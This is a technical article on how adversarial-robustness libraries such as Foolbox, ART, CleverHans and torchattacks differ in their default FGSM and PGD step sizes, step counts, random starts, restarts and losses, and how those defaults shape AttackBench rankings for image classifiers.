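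The libraries' agreement is also not entirely independent evidence that each one is correct. ART's documentation has the same explanation, word for word, as the source code of CleverHans 2.1.0 for why the attack is called the Fast Gradient Method (it covers norms other than ℓ∞). CleverHans is older, so ART's developers presumably took the text from it, and they may have borrowed some of the design too.

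### Under ℓ2, the length of the gradient matters again

The ℓ2 version divides the gradient by its length. In the two-pixel example, the length is $5q \approx 1.91$ and the result is $(0.6,\ -0.8)$. A step of 0.1 moves the input to $(1.01,\ 0.42)$, and clipping changes this to $(1.00,\ 0.42)$. Here $m = 0.01$, so the model is still correct, but only barely.

In exact arithmetic, this version is as indifferent to scale as the sign is, because averaging over a batch shrinks the gradient and its length by the same factor. In real code, though, the division fails when the gradient is zero. Programmers therefore add a small constant $c$ to the length, or set a minimum for it. With an added constant, the length of the step becomes

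$$\varepsilon \cdot \frac{\|g\|_2}{\|g\|_2 + c},$$

which does depend on scale. The effect is negligible unless the gradient is about as small as the constant, but gradients do get that small when a model is very confident. Suppose the model in the example gave the wrong class a probability of only 2 in a million. The gradient would have length $10^{-5}$, and averaging over 128 images would reduce it to about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. If the code adds $10^{-7}$ to the length, the step covers only 44% of ε. If the code sets a minimum length of $10^{-6}$, the step covers 8%. With a minimum of $10^{-12}$ it covers the full distance.

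CleverHans has a guard of this kind. In IRT SystemX's *Coverage for robustAI/advertrain/dependencies/cleverhans/utils.py*, the function that trims an ℓ2 perturbation to the budget never divides by less than $10^{-12}$. This minimum is harmless when applied to the length itself. But if the function that scales the FGSM step applies it to the squared length, before taking the square root, the smallest possible divisor is $10^{-6}$, and very confident predictions would get too short a step.

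Under ℓ2, the order of clipping and scaling can also decide whether an attack succeeds. In the example, clipping shortens the total change from 0.1 to 0.094 because the first pixel can't use its full share. Code that stretched the step after clipping to bring the total back to 0.1 would move the second pixel to 0.413, where $m$ is about −0.016 and the attack succeeds. Under ℓ∞ the limit applies to each pixel separately, so clipping one doesn't allow the others to change more. CleverHans's function clips last and leaves the change short. Foolbox offers "clipping-aware" versions of some of its random-noise attacks, but its documentation lists no such version of the fast gradient method.

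### What probably causes the measured ℓ2 gaps

On C1, the undefended model, ART scored 0.4 points and CleverHans 1.2 points below Foolbox and DeepRobust. On C4 both were 0.8 points behind.

The guard against division by zero is probably the main cause on C1, though this is an inference from the scores. Undefended networks tend to be very confident, so one would expect the smallest gradients here. All four libraries also fool the same share of images on C1 (98.6%), so they differ in how large a change they need.

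The benchmark's search would hide most of the effect. If a step is too short, the search doubles ε until the step is long enough, then records the actual size of the change. A step that covers 8% of ε needs about four extra doublings, out of what seem to be 20 runs. Only a step tens of thousands of times too short would leave the search too few runs to narrow down the distance properly. A milder shortfall can still change the result slightly, because the search then tries different distances along the same line and may settle on a different point where the line crosses into a wrong class.

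The guard doesn't explain every difference. On C2, only DeepRobust falls behind, by half a point, and it also fools slightly fewer images (97.6% against 98.2%). On C5, ART and CleverHans are ahead by only 0.1.

If the explanation is right, a test at a fixed ε could show larger gaps than AttackBench does. Such a test has no search to make up for a short step, so an image with a tiny gradient would barely change, and the model would look robust on the images where it is most confident. Anyone can check for this by measuring the ℓ2 length of each change, which should equal ε except where clipping has shortened it.

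### When "FGSM" means a different procedure

The libraries agree this closely in their current versions with extra options switched off. Older results may not match, because Foolbox's FGSM used to search for the smallest successful step.

Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the documentation for version 2.3.0, still describes this search. By default, the search tries up to 1,000 sizes between 0 and 1. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, these are about 0.001 apart, or a quarter of one brightness level. The largest would turn nearly every pixel fully dark or fully bright, so the attack's eventual success rate is almost no help in judging how often it succeeds within a budget of 8/255. To get that rate, a user had to count the images that needed a change of 8/255 or less.

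Even that count required some care, because Foolbox 2 measured distance by the mean squared change by default. An unclipped step of 8/255 has a mean squared change of about 0.001, so a reader who mistook that number for an ℓ∞ distance would think the change was about 30 times smaller than it was. Users could also run the ordinary single-step attack in Foolbox 2 by passing a list with one step size.

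In Foolbox 3, FGSM takes one step of a size that the user sets. The documentation for version 3.0.2 already lists the random start as the attack's only option, so the change came with the move from version 2 to version 3. The name `FGSM` refers to the searching attack in version 2 and to the single-step attack in version 3, so a paper that reports "FGSM from Foolbox" without a version number could mean either.

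ART's optional `minimal` search increases the perturbation size in steps of 0.1 up to 0.3 by default, so it tries only three sizes. The smallest is more than three times 8/255. With the step left at 0.1, the search will never find a success at the budgets common for CIFAR-10, even if the model is easy to fool at those budgets.

Foolbox's random start also changes the attack. Suppose the starting point is uniformly random within the ℓ∞ budget, and the attack takes one step of size ε and projects the result back into the budget. A pixel whose random offset is in the direction of the step ends a full ε from its original value, while any other pixel ends between 0 and ε from it. Pixels therefore move an average of three quarters of ε in the intended direction, compared with a full ε in plain FGSM (ignoring clipping). If the loss is close to linear near the image, the random start weakens the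 attack. It also produces a different image on each run, so two runs of the same library agree pixel by pixel only if they use the same random numbers.

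## How do default step sizes and step counts change the result of PGD?

The libraries have very different defaults for PGD's step size and number of steps. In Foolbox, the step size is also a fraction of ε, while in the other three libraries it is in pixel units. If a user sets only ε, the same attack can therefore barely cross the allowed range in one library and overshoot it at every step in another.

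### The defaults

The table lists the defaults for ℓ∞ attacks on pixel values between 0 and 1. The last column is the step size times the number of steps, which is the furthest a pixel value could move if nothing limited the change.

| Library | ε | Step size α | Steps | Random start | Furthest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox 3, PGD | user sets it | ε/30 | 40 | yes | 1.33ε |
| Foolbox 3, BIM | user sets it | ε/5 | 10 | no | 2ε |
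| torchattacks 3, PGD | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | yes | 2.5ε |
| ART 1.20, PGD | 0.3 | 0.1 | 100 | no | 33ε |
| CleverHans 4 (PyTorch), PGD | user sets it | user sets it | user sets it | yes | depends on the user |

The ART row is less certain than the others and is worth checking by printing the attack's settings in the installed version. ART's documentation does list the same ε of 0.3 and step of 0.1 for the Wasserstein attack, which is also iterative.

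The CleverHans row is based on an adapted copy of the library's PyTorch function, IRT SystemX's *Source code for advertrain.dependencies.cleverhans.projected_gradient_descent*. The function has no default for ε, the step size or the number of steps. This may be why AttackBench has no scores for CleverHans's PGD.

For ℓ2 attacks, Foolbox uses 50 steps of ε/40, and Torchattacks uses 10 steps of 0.2 with an ε of 1.

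Copying an example from the documentation can also change the attack. The usage example in the Torchattacks source code sets the step size to 1/255, half the default, and keeps the 10 steps. At an ε of 8/255, this reduces the total distance the steps can cover from 2.5ε to 1.25ε.

### How far does a pixel need to move?

If PGD starts at the clean image, a pixel has to move ε to reach the edge of its allowed range. After a random start, it may have to move up to 2ε, because it may begin at the opposite edge. Foolbox's 40 steps cover only 1.33ε, so a pixel that starts near one edge can't reach the other.

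The size of this effect is easy to work out when the loss is linear, so that the gradient at each pixel keeps the same sign throughout. Let $d = N\alpha/\varepsilon$ be the furthest move as a multiple of ε, where $N$ is the number of steps. A pixel that starts at a uniformly random position then ends, on average, at a distance of

$$\Big(d - \frac{d^2}{4}\Big)\,\varepsilon \quad \text{for } d \le 2, \qquad \varepsilon \quad \text{for } d > 2$$

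from its original value, measured in the direction that raises the loss. (This ignores clipping to the valid pixel range.)

For Foolbox, $d = 4/3$, and the average is 0.89ε because a third of the pixels start too far from their target edge to reach it. On a perfectly linear loss, Foolbox's default PGD would therefore raise the loss by 11% less than FGSM, despite computing 40 gradients to FGSM's one. Sixty steps would remove the shortfall. Real networks are not linear, and recomputing the gradient usually adds much more to the loss than the shortfall removes, but the shortfall is still a reason to raise Foolbox's step count. AttackBench can't show its effect because it ran Foolbox's PGD for 99 steps, enough to move a pixel 3.3ε.

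In Foolbox the furthest move is 1.33ε at every budget. In torchattacks and ART, it depends on ε:

| ε | Foolbox: one step / all 40 | torchattacks: one step / all 10 | ART: one step / all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.033ε / 1.33ε | 2ε / 20ε | 25.5ε / 2,550ε |
| 8/255 | 0.033ε / 1.33ε | 0.25ε / 2.5ε | 3.19ε / 319ε |
| 16/255 | 0.033ε / 1.33ε | 0.125ε / 1.25ε | 1.59ε / 159ε |
| 0.3 | 0.033ε / 1.33ε | 0.026ε / 0.26ε | 0.33ε / 33ε |

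The torchattacks defaults suit an ε of 8/255, where a pixel can cross the whole allowed range in eight of the ten steps, but they suit larger values of ε less well. An ε of 0.3 is common for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. If a user raises ε to 0.3 and changes nothing else, the ten steps add up to only about a quarter of ε. By the formula above, a pixel then ends on average 0.24ε from its original value in the useful direction.

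The difference between a relative and a fixed step size matters most to people who plot robust accuracy against ε. Foolbox's relative step scales the same attack to each budget. A fixed step is too coarse at small budgets, and the attack takes too few steps at large ones. Both errors make the model look more robust than it is.

### What happens when the step is larger than the budget?

Suppose α is at least 2ε. Wherever a pixel is within its allowed range, one step under the ℓ∞ norm carries it to the edge or beyond, and the projection puts it back on the edge. The PGD update then reduces to

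$$x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(g_t)\big),$$

which is the FGSM formula with the gradient taken at the current iterate. The attack visits only the corners of the ε-ball, where every pixel has changed by the full ε in one direction or the other (apart from clipping and pixels with a gradient of exactly zero). It never tries anything in between.

The default step size in torchattacks has this effect at any ε up to 1/255. An ART step of 0.1 has the same effect up to ε = 12.75/255, a range that includes the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Without a random start, the first iteration of such an attack produces exactly the FGSM image.

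A one-pixel example shows how this can make an attack fail. Let $u$ be the pixel's change as a fraction of ε, so that $u$ runs from −1 to 1, and suppose the model is right whenever

$$m(u) = (u - 0.45)^2 - 0.0225$$

is positive. The model is then wrong only for $u$ between 0.3 and 0.6. Starting from the clean image at $u = 0$ with ε = 8/255, the three step sizes give different results:

- With ART's step of 3.19ε, the pixel jumps to 1. The gradient there points back down, so the next step takes it to −1, and the one after that to 1 again. It alternates between the two edges forever and never fools the model.
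- With torchattacks's step of 0.25ε, the pixel moves to 0.25 and then to 0.5, where the model is wrong.
- With Foolbox's step of ε/30, the pixel moves up slowly and fools the model at the tenth step.

Running ART's version for 1,000 steps instead of 100 wouldn't help.

The older TensorFlow code of CleverHans stops with an error if the step is larger than ε, and so does IRT SystemX's copy of the PyTorch function. CleverHans would therefore stop with an error if given torchattacks's default step at an ε of 1/255, while torchattacks runs it without a warning.

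It is less clear what ART does when the step is larger than the budget. AttackBench's search begins at a budget of 1/255, yet ART's PGD ran, and the undefended model C1 misclassified every image. Either ART accepts a step far larger than the budget, or the benchmark's code made the step smaller. A user who wants to run ART at 8/255 should set the step explicitly, because ART may not raise an error if the step is too large.

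A step that is too large does less harm under the ℓ2 norm than under ℓ∞. The ℓ2 projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε but roughly keeps its direction, which follows the gradient. As the gradient turns, the iterate can move smoothly over the surface of the ℓ2 ball, whereas under ℓ∞ it can only jump between corners.

### Does this explain AttackBench's reversed rankings?

Step size plausibly explains why Foolbox's ℓ∞ PGD ranked first among the three libraries on the undefended model C1 but last on the adversarially trained C5. Attacks on an undefended model succeed at very small budgets, where the fixed steps of torchattacks and ART are far too long. Attacks on a robust model need larger budgets, where a step of 2/255 is a reasonable fraction of ε.

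The benchmark's own scores allow a test of this. Foolbox's BIM always takes steps of 0.2ε. Torchattacks's PGD takes steps of the same relative length when ε is 10/255 under ℓ∞ or 1 under ℓ2. If step size is what matters, the two attacks should score about the same on models that need budgets of roughly that size, and torchattacks should fall behind on models that need much smaller ones. The table shows by how many points torchattacks's PGD trails Foolbox's BIM in the results from Cinà and colleagues:

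| Norm | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 9.8 | 0.6 | 13.2 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| ℓ2 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 17.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 |

The gap is large on C1 under ℓ∞ and almost disappears on C5 under both norms, as expected from the explanation. The random start in torchattacks also seems to weaken PGD very little on C5, since BIM, which starts from the clean image, scores about the same.

C3 is a defended model, yet torchattacks falls even further behind on it than on C1, so the ranking doesn't simply reverse between undefended and defended models. The step-size explanation can still hold if attacks succeed on C3 at small perturbation budgets despite its defence. The distances that AttackBench saves for each image would show whether they do.

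Foolbox's weaker result on C5 probably has a different cause, its very short step of ε/30. Its PGD scores 3.2 points below torchattacks's PGD there, although both use a random start. In 99 steps, a pixel can cross the whole range if its gradient keeps the same sign, but it progresses much more slowly if the sign keeps changing.

ART may do well on C5, even though it only jumps between corners, because such an attack can still converge. If the gradient at a corner points outwards at every pixel, the next step leads back to the same corner, and the attack has found a local maximum of the loss within the ball. This is more likely in a robust model, whose gradient tends to change slowly between nearby images. In an undefended model, the gradients at the old and new corners may be almost unrelated, so the attack keeps jumping. ART also has the best PGD score of the three libraries on C4, whose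 defence makes the gradients noisy. Long jumps may help there because each one tries a very different image.

If this explanation is right, it should also hold for the other two libraries in the benchmark. AdvLib's ℓ∞ scores rise and fall across the models much as Foolbox's do, so it should use a relative step by default. DeepRobust's scores stay close to those of torchattacks, so its default step should be fixed.

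All of this assumes that the benchmark kept the libraries' default step sizes. The paper doesn't list them, so confirming this would require checking the benchmark's configuration files. A direct experiment would be better. Foolbox also accepts an absolute step size, so anyone could run its PGD on C1 with a step of 2/255. If step size explains the gap, Foolbox's score should fall from 95.4 to near torchattacks's 88.6. The package by Trebiani and colleagues would make this fairly quick to try.

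Cinà and colleagues found that none of the attacks at the top of their rankings keeps a fixed step size, and many shorten the step as they run. This fits the arithmetic above, since long steps cover distance early on and short ones allow a precise finish. But step size may not explain why these attacks are stronger, because they also differ from PGD in other ways. Foolbox's BIM came third under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 even though it keeps the step size fixed throughout each run.

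### What happens when an attack stops too early?

The best evidence on step counts comes from repeat evaluations of published defences. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) examined seven defences, most of which they chose because the original evaluations were known to be wrong. They tested each on 100 images, with an ε of 8/255 for the CIFAR-10 models.

Their clearest case is ensemble diversity, a defence that combines several networks and trains them to differ from one another. Its inventors evaluated it with 10 steps of PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 48%. When Pintor and colleagues raised the number of steps to 100, robust accuracy fell to 0%, so the whole 48% came from stopping the attack too early. Ten steps is also the current default in torchattacks.

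Other defences failed in similar ways, but there the number of steps was only part of the problem:

- One defence, built from detectors of adversarial examples, had a robust accuracy of 77% under a 50-step PGD that used the raw gradient, without taking its sign or dividing by its length. The gradients were very small, so the attack hardly moved. With 100 steps and normalised gradients, the robust accuracy fell to 1%.
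- Deep neural rejection, which adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs, fell from 75% to 3%. The repaired attack took more steps and also avoided getting stuck in the reject class.

They cite a third evaluation, which used only seven steps against a defence called thermometer encoding. Ten steps may still be enough in some cases, because the number required depends on the model and the step size. Evaluators can find out by checking whether more steps change the result.

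To detect unfinished attacks automatically, Pintor and colleagues check whether the loss was still improving near the end. They describe attacks as minimising a loss, so lower is better for the attacker. Let $\hat L^{(i)}$ be the lowest loss that the attack has reached by step $i$. For a run of $n$ steps, they calculate

$$D = \frac{\big|\hat L^{(n)} - \hat L^{(n-k)}\big|}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}},$$

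which is the share of the total improvement that came in the last $k$ steps. With $k = 10$, they count an attack as unfinished if $D$ is at least 1%. If the loss fell from 5 to 1 over 100 steps, for example, and from 1.2 to 1 in the last ten, then $D = 0.2/4 = 5\%$, and the attack needs more steps.

If an attack has only 10 steps, the last ten steps are the entire run, so $D$ is 100% whenever the attack makes any progress. The test flagged every image in the original evaluation of ensemble diversity, but it would also have flagged a 10-step attack that had stopped making progress after five. Using the test on torchattacks's default PGD requires a smaller $k$ or a longer run.

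The test also can't detect a step that is too long. In the one-pixel example, ART's attack jumps between the two edges and never improves on its starting loss, so there is no late improvement to detect. The paper's remedy is to increase the step size or the number of steps, but a longer step is the wrong fix in this case. Pintor and colleagues used a step of 0.03 at an ε of 8/255 on an ordinary adversarially trained network. If they measured the step per pixel, it was about 96% of the budget. The test didn't flag the attack, but shorter steps might still have fooled the model on more images.

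### How have the defaults changed?

Older papers may have used different defaults, even if they name the same library and attack. These are the earlier ℓ∞ settings for Foolbox and CleverHans:

| Library | Attack | ε | Step size | Steps | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foolbox 2.3.0 | PGD | 0.3 (starting value) | 0.01 (starting value) | 40 | no |
| Foolbox 2.3.0 | RandomPGD | 0.3 (starting value) | 0.01 (starting value) | 40 | yes |
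| Foolbox 2.3.0 | BIM | 0.3 (starting value) | 0.05 (starting value) | 10 | no |
| CleverHans (TensorFlow) | PGD | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | yes |

Foolbox made the largest change. In version 2, PGD by default ran a 20-round binary search for the smallest ε that worked, instead of using the user's ε throughout, and scaled the step size in proportion to ε. The documentation for version 2.3.0 states that the user's ε is only a starting value when the search is on.

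As with FGSM in version 2, a user who wanted a success rate at 8/255 had to turn the search off or count only the changes within that budget. With the search on, the ε setting controlled the ratio of the step size to the budget rather than the budget itself. If the user lowered ε from 0.3 to 8/255 and left the step at 0.01, the step rose from 3% to 32% of ε, and the search kept that ratio at every budget.

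Foolbox 3 dropped the search from PGD but kept the old ratio of step size to ε, and its documentation still gives the default of ε/30 as 0.01 divided by 0.3. BIM's default step size rose slightly, from ε/6 to ε/5. The name `PGD` refers to an attack without a random start in version 2 and to one with a random start in version 3.

The TensorFlow version of CleverHans defaulted to 10 steps of 0.05 with an ε of 0.3, enough to move a pixel by 1.67ε. The PyTorch version has no defaults for these three settings, so the user must choose them. This is less convenient, but users know which settings they ran and can report them.

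## How much do random starts and restarts matter?

On a robust CIFAR-10 model, ten restarts of PGD lowered the measured robust accuracy by about two percentage points. A single run often fools an undefended model on every image, so restarts can't lower its accuracy further. Changing the random seed probably shifts the result by only about a tenth of a percentage point on a test set of 10,000 images. Restarts require many more passes through the model, so they can make an attack look far weaker than it is if a benchmark limits those passes.

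### What a random start is for

PGD increases the loss from its starting point, so it can end at a local maximum where the model still classifies the image correctly, even though a higher maximum exists elsewhere within the perturbation budget. If it always starts from the clean image, it reaches the same local maximum every time.

Suppose again that the attack changes one pixel, and let $u$ be the change in units of ε. The loss is lowest at $u = -0.4$ and rises on both sides, and the model is wrong only close to $u = -1$. PGD with small steps fails if it starts from the clean image at $u = 0$, because it increases $u$ to raise the loss. A start drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a 0.3 probability of being below −0.4, and from there PGD moves to −1 and fools the model.

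### How the libraries draw the starting point

Under ℓ∞, torchattacks adds an independent uniform random value between −ε and ε to each pixel and then clips the image to the valid range. CleverHans does the same if the user supplies the pixel limits. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube, so these draws sample it uniformly.

Clipping interferes with this a little. Half of the random values are negative, and clipping returns a completely black pixel to zero when a negative value is added. About half of the black pixels in an MNIST digit therefore start unchanged.

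Under ℓ2, a "uniformly random" start can be uniform in distance or uniform by volume. Torchattacks picks a random direction and a distance drawn uniformly between 0 and ε, so the average start is ε/2 from the original input. These starts aren't uniform by volume, although a comment in the code calls them uniformly random. *Generate random points inside a sphere* (Cook) explains that a uniform distance puts too many points near the centre, because the volume within distance $r$ grows as $r^n$ in $n$ dimensions. Taking the $n$th root of the uniform random number before multiplying it by ε corrects this.

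For a CIFAR-10 image, $n$ is 3,072, and the correction is drastic. Half of all points drawn by volume lie in the outermost 0.023% of the radius. The chance of one landing in the inner half is about 1 in $10^{925}$. These are the rules for each library, with typical distances before clipping:

| Library | How it draws an ℓ2 start | Typical distance from the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| torchattacks | random direction, uniform distance | anywhere from 0 to ε |
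| CleverHans (TensorFlow) | uniform in the ball | almost exactly ε |
| CleverHans (PyTorch) | uniform noise on each pixel, trimmed to the budget | ε |
| Foolbox 3 | probably uniform by volume | almost exactly ε |
| ART | probably uniform by volume | almost exactly ε |

The evidence for the Foolbox entry is indirect. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Source code for rai_toolbox.perturbations.init* cites Foolbox for a sampler that draws $n+2$ Gaussian values, scales them to unit length and drops two, which gives a uniform point in the ball. The ART entry is the least certain. Users can check any entry by running the attack for one step of negligible length and measuring how far the result is from the clean image.

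The difference between the two rules is modest for a reasonably long attack. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so starting far from the clean image uses up budget on a useless change that PGD then has to undo. If the loss is linear and PGD takes ten steps of 0.2ε, the torchattacks default, it ends ε along the gradient when it starts from the clean image, 0.98ε when it starts halfway to the surface of the ε-ball, and 0.95ε when it starts on the surface. With Foolbox's default of 50 steps of ε/40, a start on the surface gets only 0.85ε along the gradient. Taking more steps fixes this, as it does in the ℓ∞ version.

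### CleverHans's separate start range

Both versions of CleverHans let the user set the range of the random start separately from ε. In the TensorFlow version, `rand_init_eps` is the radius of the ball that the start is drawn from. In the PyTorch version, which IRT SystemX copied, `rand_minmax` is the largest noise value for any single pixel, whatever the norm. Both arguments default to ε, and both versions then limit the starting perturbation to ε.

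Under ℓ∞ the two arguments do the same thing. A value of 2ε puts half the pixels exactly at the edge of their allowed range, because the code clips any perturbation larger than ε back to ε.

Under ℓ2, the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions differ. Noise of up to ±ε on each of 3,072 values has a length of about 32ε, so the PyTorch version shortens it to put practically every start on the surface of the ball. Halving `rand_minmax` still leaves a length of about 16ε, so the start stays on the surface. To start inside the ball, a user would have to set `rand_minmax` below about ε/32. In the TensorFlow version, halving `rand_init_eps` roughly halves the start's distance from the original input.

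The class description in the TensorFlow code still says that PGD applies when `rand_minmax` is larger than 0, but the function doesn't read an argument of that name. Someone who passes `rand_minmax=0` to get BIM will see a warning about unused arguments, and the attack will still use a random start.

### The arithmetic of restarts

If one run fools an image with probability $p$, and the runs use independent random numbers, then at least one of $k$ runs fools it with probability

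$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

In the one-pixel example $p = 0.3$, so five runs succeed with probability $1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$.

It would be a mistake to apply this formula to the success rate of a whole test set. A rate of 30% can come from very different mixtures of images:

| Mixture of images | One run | Five runs |
|---|---|---|
| every image has $p = 0.3$ | 30% | 83% |
| 20% always fooled, 20% with $p = 0.5$, 60% never fooled | 30% | 39% |
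| 30% always fooled, 70% never fooled | 30% | 30% |

Runs across a test set aren't independent, which the formula requires them to be, because images differ in difficulty. If the first run fails on an image, the image is probably hard, and the second run is more likely to fail too. The 83% is therefore the most that five runs can reach on average from a single-run rate of 30%.

Torchattacks' version of APGD uses a default seed of 0 for its starting point, so calling it five times with the default settings probably produces the same run five times.

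### Best result per input, or best whole run?

Suppose one run fools 500 of 1,000 images and another fools 505, with 480 images in common. Keeping the best result for each image gives 525 fooled images, while keeping the better of the two whole runs gives 505. Only the first count measures how many images the attack can fool, since an attacker can use a different start for each image.

PGD in torchattacks has no setting for restarts. The Torchattacks project description shows how to get them by chaining several PGD attacks in a wrapper called `MultiAttack`, which runs each later attack on the images that the earlier ones failed on. Foolbox lists no restart setting for PGD either, so users have to repeat the attack and combine the results themselves.

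In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), the PGD attack in *art.attacks.evasion* sets the number of random starts with `num_random_init`. A value of 0 starts from the clean image, 1 uses a single random start, and 5 does five complete runs. Recent versions appear to combine the runs per input, so an image counts as fooled if any run fools it, while older ones seem to have kept the whole run with the highest success rate. It is safer to test the installed version. One can run ART once with five starts, then five times with one start each, and count the images that at least one of the single-start runs fooled. If the five-start result is close to that count, ART combines runs per input. If it is closer to the count from the best single-start run, ART keeps whole runs. The test needs a model on which these two counts differ clearly.

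A third rule is to keep the example with the highest loss for each image, as in SecML-Torch's tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles*. This usually gives the same result as keeping successes, but it can discard a successful example. Suppose one run lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.45 and raises a wrong class to 0.55. The model is now wrong, with a cross-entropy of 0.80. Another run lowers the correct class to 0.30 but spreads the rest evenly over nine other classes. The model is still right, but the cross-entropy is 1.20, so this rule keeps the failed example instead of the successful one.

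### What restarts gained in practice

The same tutorial shows how little there is to gain on an undefended model. It runs PGD on 20 CIFAR-10 images with an ε of 4/255 and 20 steps of 1/255. The first run takes accuracy from 95% to 0%, and so does each of the three further runs. (The text introduces the network as a robust model, but the code loads an ordinary pretrained ResNet-20.)

Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019), in *WITCHcraft*, attacked a much harder target, a well-known adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and measured these robust accuracies:

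| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 47.04% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 10 restarts | 45.21% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 45.29% |
| WITCHcraft, 20 steps | 45.92% |
| WITCHcraft, 100 steps | 45.20% |

The restarts lowered robust accuracy by 1.83 points. Nearly every image that survived the first run also survived all the others. If every image had the same chance of fooling the model in each run, ten runs would have left a robust accuracy of about 0.05%.

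A single run of 100 steps gained 1.75 points with roughly half the computation, so longer runs were the more efficient choice on this model. WITCHcraft is PGD with a random step length for each pixel at each step. With 20 steps and no restarts, it gained 1.12 points over PGD, so some of the benefit of randomness doesn't require a new starting point.

*Less is more*, a study of which parts of AutoAttack matter, reports that gains from random initialisation may vary with the model's architecture.

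### How much does the seed change the result?

Chiang and colleagues averaged some of their curves over six or eight trials but don't report how much the trials differed. Their restart result still puts an upper limit on that variation, because restarts help on the same images that make the result vary.

Let $p_i$ be the chance that one run fools image $i$, and let $N$ be the number of images. The expected robust accuracy is the average of $1-p_i$ after one run and of $(1-p_i)^2$ after two, if one keeps the best result per input. The second run therefore gains

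$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i).$$

If the random numbers for different images are independent, the variance of a single run's robust accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{G}{N}.$$

In the *WITCHcraft* experiment, the second run can't have gained more than all the restarts together, so $G$ was at most about 0.018. This means the standard deviation between seeds was at most about 0.14 percentage points on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Chance alone should rarely make two libraries that run the same PGD on such a model differ by more than 0.4 points.

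The limit rises on small samples, to 1.4 points for 100 images and 1.9 points for 50, which is about one image. Two seeds can also disagree about individual images while giving nearly the same total. With the same value of $G$, they could disagree on up to 3.7% of the images.

A researcher who keeps only the best whole run loses most of the gain from restarts. The best of ten runs is typically about 1.5 standard deviations better than the average run. On this model that would be at most 0.2 points, compared with the 1.83 points that restarts gained.

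### The case of ART's APGD

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced APGD to overcome PGD failures caused by a poor step size. APGD's ℓ1 optimality dropped from 90.9% in the original implementation to about 26% in ART. Cinà and colleagues inspected the code behind this drop and found that ART uses five random starts by default, while the original uses one.

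AttackBench's search for the smallest ε is limited to 2,000 passes per image across all the values it tries, and under ℓ1 it begins at ε = 10. Suppose one run uses 200 passes. With one start, the search can try ten values of ε. If the attack makes five full runs at each value, the search can try only two, such as 10 and 5. If an image needs a change of 6, the attack would fail at 5, and the benchmark might record a distance close to 10. Cinà and colleagues give this explanation for ART's low score.

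At a fixed ε and number of steps per run, extra starts can't reduce the number of successful attacks if the code keeps the best result for each input. With no limit on passes, ART's APGD at 8/255 is more thorough with five starts than with one. The default is a poor choice only for a benchmark that counts every pass and needs many runs per image.

The restarts may not explain the whole gap, however. ART's version averaged 822 forward and 354 backward passes per image, well below the limit of 2,000 in total, so some images must have stopped before reaching it. The original averaged 775 forward and 755 backward passes. ART's version therefore used more than two forward passes per gradient, compared with about one for the original, which would put ART at a disadvantage even with a single start.

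The scores for individual models, in percent, also suggest that something else is involved:

| Norm | Attack | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | APGD-ℓ1, original | 96 | 83 | 89 | 91 | 97 |
| ℓ1 | APGD, AdvLib | 93 | 59 | 72 | 84 | 96 |
| ℓ1 | APGD, ART | 12 | 33 | 42 | 37 | 3 |
| ℓ1 | FGSM, ART | 26 | 48 | 11 | 34 | 22 |
| ℓ2 | APGD, original | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
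| ℓ2 | APGD, ART | 95.8 | 59.0 | 95.7 | 52.8 | 54.3 |

Under ℓ2, ART's version comes within about two points of the original on C1 and C3, although the default is still five starts. Under ℓ1, it scores below ART's own single-step attack on three of the five models. The ℓ1 comparison may also involve two different algorithms. The original's row carries the name APGD-ℓ1, a variant designed for that norm, while ART's is plain APGD. AdvLib's attack, which also uses one start, averages about 81. (In their 2025 summary, Cinà and colleagues credit AdvLib with the 90.9%, but the tables show that it belongs to the original code.)

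Cinà and colleagues don't report a run of ART's APGD with a single start. That run would show how much of the 65-point gap comes from the restarts, and it requires changing only one argument.

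## Do the libraries maximise the same loss?

By default, the four libraries mostly maximise the same loss. FGSM and PGD in torchattacks, CleverHans and Foolbox maximise the cross-entropy. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) maximises the loss the user gave the model wrapper, which is usually also cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can be a poor choice, though, because its gradient can round to zero on a very confident model, and the attack then fails in all four libraries.

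### Three losses

Write $z_j$ for the logit of class $j$ and $p_j$ for its probability after softmax. For an image with label $y$, the three losses that matter here are

$$\text{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \textstyle\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

$$\text{margin} = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y, \qquad \text{DLR} = \frac{\text{margin}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

CE is cross-entropy. The margin loss (or CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner) is positive exactly when the model is wrong. DLR, the difference of logits ratio, divides the margin by the gap between the highest logit, $z_{(1)}$, and the third-highest, $z_{(3)}$, so it needs at least three classes.

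Croce and Hein designed DLR to stay the same when someone adds a constant to every logit or multiplies them all by a positive number, because neither operation changes the model's answer. Cross-entropy and the margin loss ignore the added constant but not the multiplication. Here are the three losses for a model with three classes, when the first class is the correct one:

| Logits | CE | Margin | DLR |
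|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 5, 2 | 0.051 | −3 | −0.5 |
| 80, 50, 20 | $9 \times 10^{-14}$ | −30 | −0.5 |

### Which loss does each library use?

| Library | Loss in FGSM and PGD | How to change it | Label if the user supplies none |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchattacks | cross-entropy | edit the code, or use UPGD | labels are required |
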